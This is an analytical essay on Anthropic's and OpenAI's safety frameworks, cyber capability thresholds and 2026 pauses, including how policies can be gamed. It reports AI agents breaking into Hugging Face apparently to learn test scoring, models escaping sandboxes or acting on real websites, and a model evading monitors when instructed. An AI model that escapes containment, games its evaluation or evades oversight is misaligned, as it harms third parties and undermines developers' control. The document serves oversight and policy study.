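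| What it recommends to the industry | That others adopt the same safeguards | A strong argument that state-backed users and thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The recommendation is in some ways stricter than anything Anthropic had required of itself. It covers insiders "up to and including the company's CEO", while in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

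Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

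Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about five. If one pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to four. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the combined risk from the other four by more than a quarter, perhaps because they lose access to the first company's safety research or feel less pressure to match it. Anthropic's policy doesn't include an estimate of this effect. It could be large if the company's research and example matter as much as Anthropic believes, but a pause might also persuade governments or competitors to be more careful.

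Critics can add that any company could use the same argument, and if they all did, nobody would stop. They can also point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic removed the general requirement instead of waiting for such a rival.

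The defence is that the footnote solved only half the problem, because some of the required security was unachievable and Anthropic might have had to pause for years regardless of what its competitors did. Neither Karnofsky nor GovAI's reviewers expected it to pause. The company's new undertakings have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target. METR also reviewed the risk reports and publicly disagreed with them twice.

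The defenders make a strong case about whether the old promise was credible, but a weaker one about what should have replaced it. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause when it lacked safeguards it knew how to build, and dropped that duty only for safeguards it didn't know how to build.

### Clauses about rivals

The new policy does keep some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

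| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
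| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises leave a wide gap, because neither requires Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless or just secretive. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

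Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned more loosely in its 2025 framework that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

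OpenAI's clause, like Anthropic's old footnote, keeps safeguards in force unless the company finds that a rival is careless. Anthropic's present policy doesn't require the company to delay unless it finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. This difference matters more than the detailed conditions because evidence about competitors is usually poor, and a company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing would still be bound under OpenAI's clause but not under Anthropic's present policy.

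### Telling learning from retreat

Three questions help distinguish a company that has learned something from one that is avoiding an obligation. Did the company cite new evidence that others could examine? Was a model near the threshold when the company made the change? Did the change impose any new burden on the company, or only remove one? The answers for four of Anthropic's revisions follow.

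| Revision | New evidence | Model near the line | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, version 2.0 | Yes, a review of the first year | Not very: ASL-3 was seven months away | Mixed: new duties and some relief |
| May 2025, insiders | No, only a revised argument | Yes: ASL-3 began eight days later | Relief |
| February 2026, the rewrite | Yes, over two years of experience | Yes | New reports, but relief from the costliest duty |
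| July 2026, AI research | No, issues raised in discussion | Yes | Possible relief |

The October 2024 revision looks mostly like learning. Anthropic reported where it had fallen short of its own rules, including evaluations finished three days late, and explained that testing every three months had left too little time to improve the tests. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the threshold for autonomous replication. These changes saved it work, but it also added a threshold for AI research and committed to new reports about its models and safeguards.

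The May 2025 change looks most like retreat. Previously, the only insiders ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Under the new version, it did not have to protect against anyone with lasting access to the systems that handle a model's files, or anyone who could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were the more likely danger. This may well be correct, but the company could have argued it in October 2024. Instead it did so when the standard was about to apply, and the change made the standard easier to meet.

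Anthropic's February 2026 revision was both learning and retreat. The company had learned that its tests gave ambiguous results, that governments were slow to act and that some safeguards were not feasible. It then used those lessons to release itself from the obligation that would have burdened it most. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it could barely rule out a model having reached one of its thresholds.

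Closeness to the threshold is the least reliable of the three signs, because people often notice that a definition is ambiguous only when they have to apply it. In the July 2026 revision, for example, Anthropic excluded a case from the AI research threshold one week before the date for which METR later found a crossing plausible. The timing looks suspicious, but four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on a forecast it could easily have kept private. A company trying to avoid a crossing would be unlikely to do that. By then, however, the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, so it had much less reason to conclude that it was below the threshold.

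## Cyberattack ability in 2026, with and without a threshold

Testers can measure cyberattack ability much more directly than the ability to help with a biological weapon. They can put a copy of real software on an isolated computer, tell a model to break into it, and see whether it succeeds. In 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI began to succeed against major browsers and operating systems. OpenAI had written a threshold for this ability in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had none, but Anthropic still held its model back, four months before OpenAI did.

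### OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

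- Without human intervention, it can find zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

At the High threshold, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, but the framework did not define which ones would be enough for work to resume.

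A model reached the Critical threshold within seventeen months of April 2025, when that threshold still seemed remote. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from that month, described the High threshold as vague and the Critical one as "extremely high". It also rated cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse.

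### The first High rating

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. A month later Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. To choose its tests, the company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm. Each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws worth exploiting, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI used one test for each skill. The previous model had fallen short on consistency, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. The improvement was small. The new model matched its predecessor on problems from hacking competitions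 and scored 90 percent, up from 87, on exploiting flaws in web applications.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to notice and interfere with an attack. OpenAI therefore had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out, as it had done in biology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

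The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and a trusted-access programme for advanced uses. In March OpenAI extended the High safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let a limited set of partners that maintain important software use the model for defensive work only. Anthropic said in the system card that its decision not to offer the model publicly "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

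Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 2 April, was then in force. None of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which defines catastrophe more broadly and may have a cyber threshold.

Anthropic had time to add a cyber threshold. It made an early version of the model available internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Version 3.1 followed more than five weeks later, and Anthropic has revised the policy three times since without adding one.

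Anthropic restricted the model because it could autonomously find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to use this ability first.

Anthropic's tests showed a large improvement from Claude Opus 4.6, its previous leading model, to Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of reproducing known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do so reliably. However, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences.

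Outside testers also found a significant advance. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their simulated networks, and it carried out a simulated corporate attack that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own. It could not complete a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). The testers considered these results a lower bound on its ability, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

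Anthropic concluded under its policy that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. The policy would therefore have allowed a general release, but the company made a separate judgement to restrict the model. That decision was quick and apparently sensible, and it shows that a developer can respond to a danger its policy doesn't list. But Anthropic had not said in advance which ability would lead it to restrict a model or which safeguards would let it lift the restriction.

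The restriction lasted nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic product head called this release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. In September, Anthropic still gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

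### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and what MacRumors (2026) describes as a more capable pre-release model. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. The company's thresholds mostly governed what it had to do before outsiders could use a model, and the public version had safeguards. But these safeguards were off during the incident as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later tested them and concluded they would have prevented the break-in.

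Capability thresholds require many tests of a model's full ability, and testers often switch safeguards off to elicit it. As a result, dangerous models sometimes run with unusually little protection. This happened at OpenAI before anyone had finished measuring how dangerous the newer model was.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model with strong cyber skills that could act alone for long periods might get past measures such as sandboxing, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. But it tied the matching safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment" and did not say whether a test counted as deployment.

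OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not cover all other runs in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the European Union, has a similar limit. It applies to the company's released models, but to internal models only in some cases where they might get around oversight.

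A stricter definition of High would not have helped, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already above the threshold. The threshold described what the model could do if asked, but the agents attacked a company without being told to. Preventing such attacks requires a rule about containing tests, and that rule can apply to any model able to use tools.

Other companies had the same gap. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. MacRumors reported that Anthropic had found similar behaviour by Claude.

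OpenAI immediately paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the longer-term changes:

- Stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and more controls between risky work and the internet, so that one breach does not open the way out.
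- Monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- For the most serious alerts, a call to staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Alignment training at more stages, to make models less likely to take unauthorised actions in the first place.

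The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's thresholds had not required this monitoring. Whether a model must be monitored now depends on its general capability and what it can access, regardless of its cyber rating.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

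OpenAI drew on three kinds of evidence, the first of which was automated tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that involves building exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra might have seen some of the flaws during training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and then exploited a different one from memory. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

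In the second kind of test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and hardened, and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the official release's defences. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

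The third kind came from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is much stronger than anything the companies had in biology. A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is direct proof of the ability, so testers can confirm that a model has it. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days, while Anthropic still lacked a firm answer about known biological weapons more than a year after first applying its precautions.

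Even so, the threshold's wording left room for judgement, because it requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described two successful attacks on such systems in a test by its own experts, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets were still beyond the model. A company that wanted to rate the model below Critical could have argued that two is not many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although by then it had decided that it could release the model safely.

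### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

The 2025 framework called for a halt to "further development" until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and tests met the requirements and were running, while a significant number of other activities were still paused.

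OpenAI can defend this on the grounds that in early August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and the framework allowed development to resume once the company had specified its safeguards, which it was doing. But it published a description of its measures without a standard outsiders could use to judge whether they were enough. OpenAI wrote the requirements, carried them out and approved the result within a month. A promise to halt until safeguards are specified is weak if the developer can specify them whenever it likes.

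The larger pause also covered other models: OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Accounts of the reason differ. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox. Fortune (2026) mentioned both the break-in and OpenAI's commitment to pause at Critical, and quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Path to Astra* (2026), however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to strengthen its training systems.

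The dates make the incident the more likely cause. OpenAI described the two weeks in the past tense on 18 August. If they were over by then, they had begun by 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. Axios also reported that OpenAI staff at a security conference that week had described deliberately slowing research to improve security.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

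### Safeguards and access

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, citing progress against misuse and in the model's own conduct. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provide further protection.

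OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. This did not prevent the release, because OpenAI treated the model's good conduct as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But with weaker monitoring, the company relied more on tests of conduct, and Astra might behave differently in real use than in those tests.

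OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and described it as its most capable broadly deployed model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Initially, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

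### The pauses of 2026 and their triggers

Three more interruptions followed in the autumn. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and tests of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new requirements about three weeks earlier, so the requirements had not fully solved the containment problem.

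At the end of September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

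The table covers publicly known pauses, delays and restrictions on models at the two companies. It leaves out routine filters and the safeguards for biology.

| When in 2026 | Company | Pause, delay or restriction | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted access for GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber uses | Threshold (High not ruled out) |
| February | Anthropic | 24-hour review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | Alignment test |
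| From 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview for selected partners only; vetted access to later Mythos models | Cyber ability, without a threshold |
| July | OpenAI | Pause of research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Incident |
| July or August, two weeks | OpenAI | Pause of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Incident, on the likeliest reading |
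| From 7 August | OpenAI | Pause of Astra work below the new security requirements | Threshold (Critical not ruled out) |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest training run on hold | Incident and threshold |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI | Delay of Astra's release, then limited access for advanced cyber work | Threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Pause of training and tests of the most capable models | Incident |
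| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Alignment test |
| 9 October | Anthropic | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Incident |

Anthropic held the February review as a precaution because, early in training, Mythos Preview seemed likely to have very strong general abilities, and the company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. No cyber threshold required the review, which was the company's first of its kind, and the model passed.

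A threshold was the only trigger in three of the eleven cases and contributed to a fourth. The measures taken in those cases mostly limited who could use a model or what staff could do with Astra. The pauses that stopped work across several models all followed incidents, except perhaps the hold on the largest run, where OpenAI was responding to both a threshold and an incident.

After the September pause, OpenAI moved its training and tests offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new arrangement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold.

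### How much difference the threshold made

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the public a strong model with cyber safeguards and reserve the most dangerous uses for approved defenders. Anthropic did this without a cyber threshold, so a company does not need one to notice a serious new ability and restrict it.

OpenAI's threshold had more effect inside the company. Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical, it extended monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security to all work with the model. The threshold also gave outsiders a published definition, a date and a promise they could compare with what OpenAI did. Anthropic explained its restriction of Mythos Preview in detail, but had made no earlier promise to compare it with.

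By Anthropic's description, Mythos Preview came close to meeting OpenAI's first condition for Critical, but nobody has published an assessment of the model against that definition. A policy like OpenAI's might have made Anthropic consider cyber safeguards for its staff's use of the model from February, when Anthropic relied on a one-day alignment review. A threshold could have made the most difference to this internal use, because Anthropic restricted public access without one.

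It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from two companies. OpenAI acted four months after Anthropic and could learn from its example. It also had a public break-in to answer for, which would have been a reason to slow down under any policy. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This may reflect the absence of a threshold, better security or more confidence. A company that crossed a cyber threshold without having had an incident would be a more informative case, but neither of these companies fits that description.

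OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI treated a model as High in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. The High level was supposed to give advance warning, but OpenAI still had no published standard for Critical when it needed one. It had to work out the safeguards while a finished model was waiting for release, which is the situation that advance commitments are meant to prevent.

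## Ways to satisfy a threshold without meeting its purpose

A company games a threshold when it follows the wording of its policy while knowingly defeating the purpose. For example, it might run only tests that its model is likely to do badly on, and then truthfully report that no test revealed a dangerous ability.

A threshold can fail without anyone gaming it. A company that gets a misleadingly low score because it forgot a standard technique has made an honest error. One that announces a weaker rule and gives its reasons has revised its policy openly, even if the revision is bad. One that ignores its own requirements has broken them rather than gamed them. To prove gaming, an outsider has to show what the company knew as well as what it did.

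### Goodhart's law

Once people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what it used to measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. It happens because people find easier ways to move the measure than changing what it is meant to track. Under its ASL-3 security standard, for instance, Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related jobs, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent. A company could reach such a figure by relabelling jobs, without making its models any harder to steal, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.

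A developer can also get a model under a threshold without lying, by choosing which test result to report. Suppose a model counts as safe if it scores below 50. Its average score is 52, but results vary between equally reasonable ways of running the test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single run has a 34 percent chance of falling below 50. If the developer runs the test in five ways and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to 88 percent, assuming the results are independent. If the developer had to report the highest score, the chance would be about 0.5 percent.

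The table sorts the ways of gaming a policy by the part they exploit.

| Part of the policy | How a company could exploit it | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and timing of tests | Pick tests that the model will probably fail, or finish them after the decision | Every test the company considered, with dates |
| Elicitation | Make little effort to draw out the model's ability | Records of all attempts, or the model itself |
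| Definition of the threshold | Read an unclear term narrowly once a model comes close | How staff understood the term before |
| Required safeguard | Weaken the standard shortly before it applies | Whether the company already met the old standard |
| Scope | Use a model heavily inside the company when the rule covers only release | Records of internal use |

Other triggers also have loopholes. A company can decide for itself that a rival is careless, keep a training run just under a compute limit, or make a model look worse at predicting text than it is.

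### Anthropic's lapses in 2024

Anthropic reported in its October 2024 review that, in one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It couldn't predict models' abilities that precisely, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. This was the fourth shortfall in the review, along with the replaced autonomy tests, the evaluations finished three days late and the missing elicitation techniques.

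The three days matter least, because Anthropic said its teams used them to improve elicitation, which would tend to raise the scores. The missing techniques and the untested buffer are more serious, because either could make a model look safer than it is. These were more likely honest mistakes than attempts to game the tests. A company trying to game its tests might do the same things, but it would be unlikely to publish them, and Anthropic had already recorded the elicitation gaps in an internal report.

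Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, but also to make its policy more flexible. The new policy had no fixed buffer, so the same shortcoming would no longer count as a lapse.

### Late reports and short tests

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from May 2025, reports that Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and that its first attempt, in April, contained little detail. The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

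Google DeepMind may have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write the report. But people outside the company could not examine the results until the model was already in use, too late to influence the release.

The shorter testing time is more worrying, because testers with only a few days have fewer chances to draw out what a model can do. In its framework that April, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. This plan is reasonable if the quick tests find nearly as much as the slow ones, but outsiders would need results from both to tell whether they do.

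### The security change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated" insiders. On 22 May, it announced that it had activated ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. Anthropic's footnote defines it by access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), not by skill, so an ordinary engineer with that access could count as sophisticated.

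Anthropic called the revision minor and justified it separately for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it considered jailbreaks a more likely danger than theft. For automated AI research, it feared that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which a model can do without being stolen.

Critics raised several objections:

- Anthropic had not said how many employees fell into the excluded group. If most of the technical staff did, the change was not minor.
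- The standard still had to stop organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that doesn't defend against the employee may also be exposed to a criminal using that employee's access.
- Thieves might want the model for commercial reasons, and copies could then spread to people who want weapons.
- ASL-3 has to be adequate for every model up to the next threshold, including models much better at AI research than Claude Opus 4.

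Anthropic's description of its security partly answers the second objection. To get temporary access to the weights, a person had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so one stolen account would be less likely to expose a model. The company was also beginning to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed. These measures also hinder dishonest employees, so the new wording did not mean that Anthropic had stopped defending against them.

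The policy required ASL-3 security, or an equally strong temporary measure, for any model that Anthropic could not clear. If the company already met the old standard, it is unclear why it needed to change the standard that week. If it did not, it may have been out of compliance before 14 May. The explanation may be innocent. Anthropic may have had adequate temporary measures, may not yet have reached a decision about the model, or may have noticed while preparing to apply the standard that the wording required protection it considered pointless. It has not published enough to show whether it complied.

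Anthropic made this revision openly, publishing the new text and its reasons. The revision is also the clearest case in the public record of a company weakening a safeguard just before it was due. It would be gaming only if Anthropic knew that the excluded employees posed a serious risk of catastrophe, and no public evidence shows that it did.

Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its new filters on Opus 4 initially targeted only biological ones. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote to its report and was considering whether to extend the filters to the other types. Since it was mainly concerned about the model's biological risks, the choice looks more like setting priorities than evasion.

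### Complaints under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. In February, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks but had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

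OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked. It called its wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The framework's wording supports the critics more than it supports OpenAI. For each threshold, the framework lists the risk in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cyber ability include protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no exception for models without autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the description of the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, long before the dispute, described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against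 misalignment. However, a separate table favours OpenAI's reading. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any area and also has long-range autonomy, a rule that would add little for cyber if a High rating were enough to require those safeguards.

If OpenAI was right about the model, it did the opposite of gaming: it departed from the wording but kept to the purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

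OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, but for autonomy it concluded from proxy tests that the ability was absent and left out the safeguards. Taking the same precaution for autonomy would have been more consistent, although it would also have delayed the release or required more work.

A second complaint came in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The framework describes three risk tiers for each of three dangers, including loss of control, and an exploratory approach to a fourth, harmful manipulation. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that it was confident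 it complied and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's promise was less definite than the complaint suggests. In the governance framework, OpenAI committed to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing details of its assessments, but it did not clearly promise to publish a tier for every danger. Leaving out the tier for cyberattacks makes little difference, because the third tier is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold and OpenAI had announced that Astra was Critical.

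Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. A model in the second loss-of-control tier can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so readers would want to know which tier the company chose and why. OpenAI did not publish the tier, perhaps because it called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

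After the first complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has found that OpenAI violated SB 53. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less and write vaguely, because it holds them to rules they choose themselves.

### Internal use

When rules apply mainly to release, a company can comply with them and still run a dangerous model on its own computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test.

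The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, presents this as a deliberate choice. It alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards during testing and training, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53.

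OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Testers have a legitimate reason to remove safeguards when they are eliciting a model's capabilities. OpenAI also says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If that is true, OpenAI was not knowingly exploiting a gap in its rules, though it may have been negligent. The allegation that it misled the public is more serious, but no court has ruled on it.

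### What outsiders can see

None of these cases proves gaming. They include admitted errors, one badly timed revision, disputes over what OpenAI's promises meant, and a lawsuit that has only begun. Anthropic's 2024 lapses are public because Anthropic reported them.

Proof that a developer had satisfied a threshold without meeting its purpose would usually be inside the company. Developers choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy decided what any unintentionally ambiguous passage meant. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could notice that an evaluation was three days late without learning whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. If Anthropic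 did not release a model publicly, it expected to share the evaluation details with a government body instead of publishing them.

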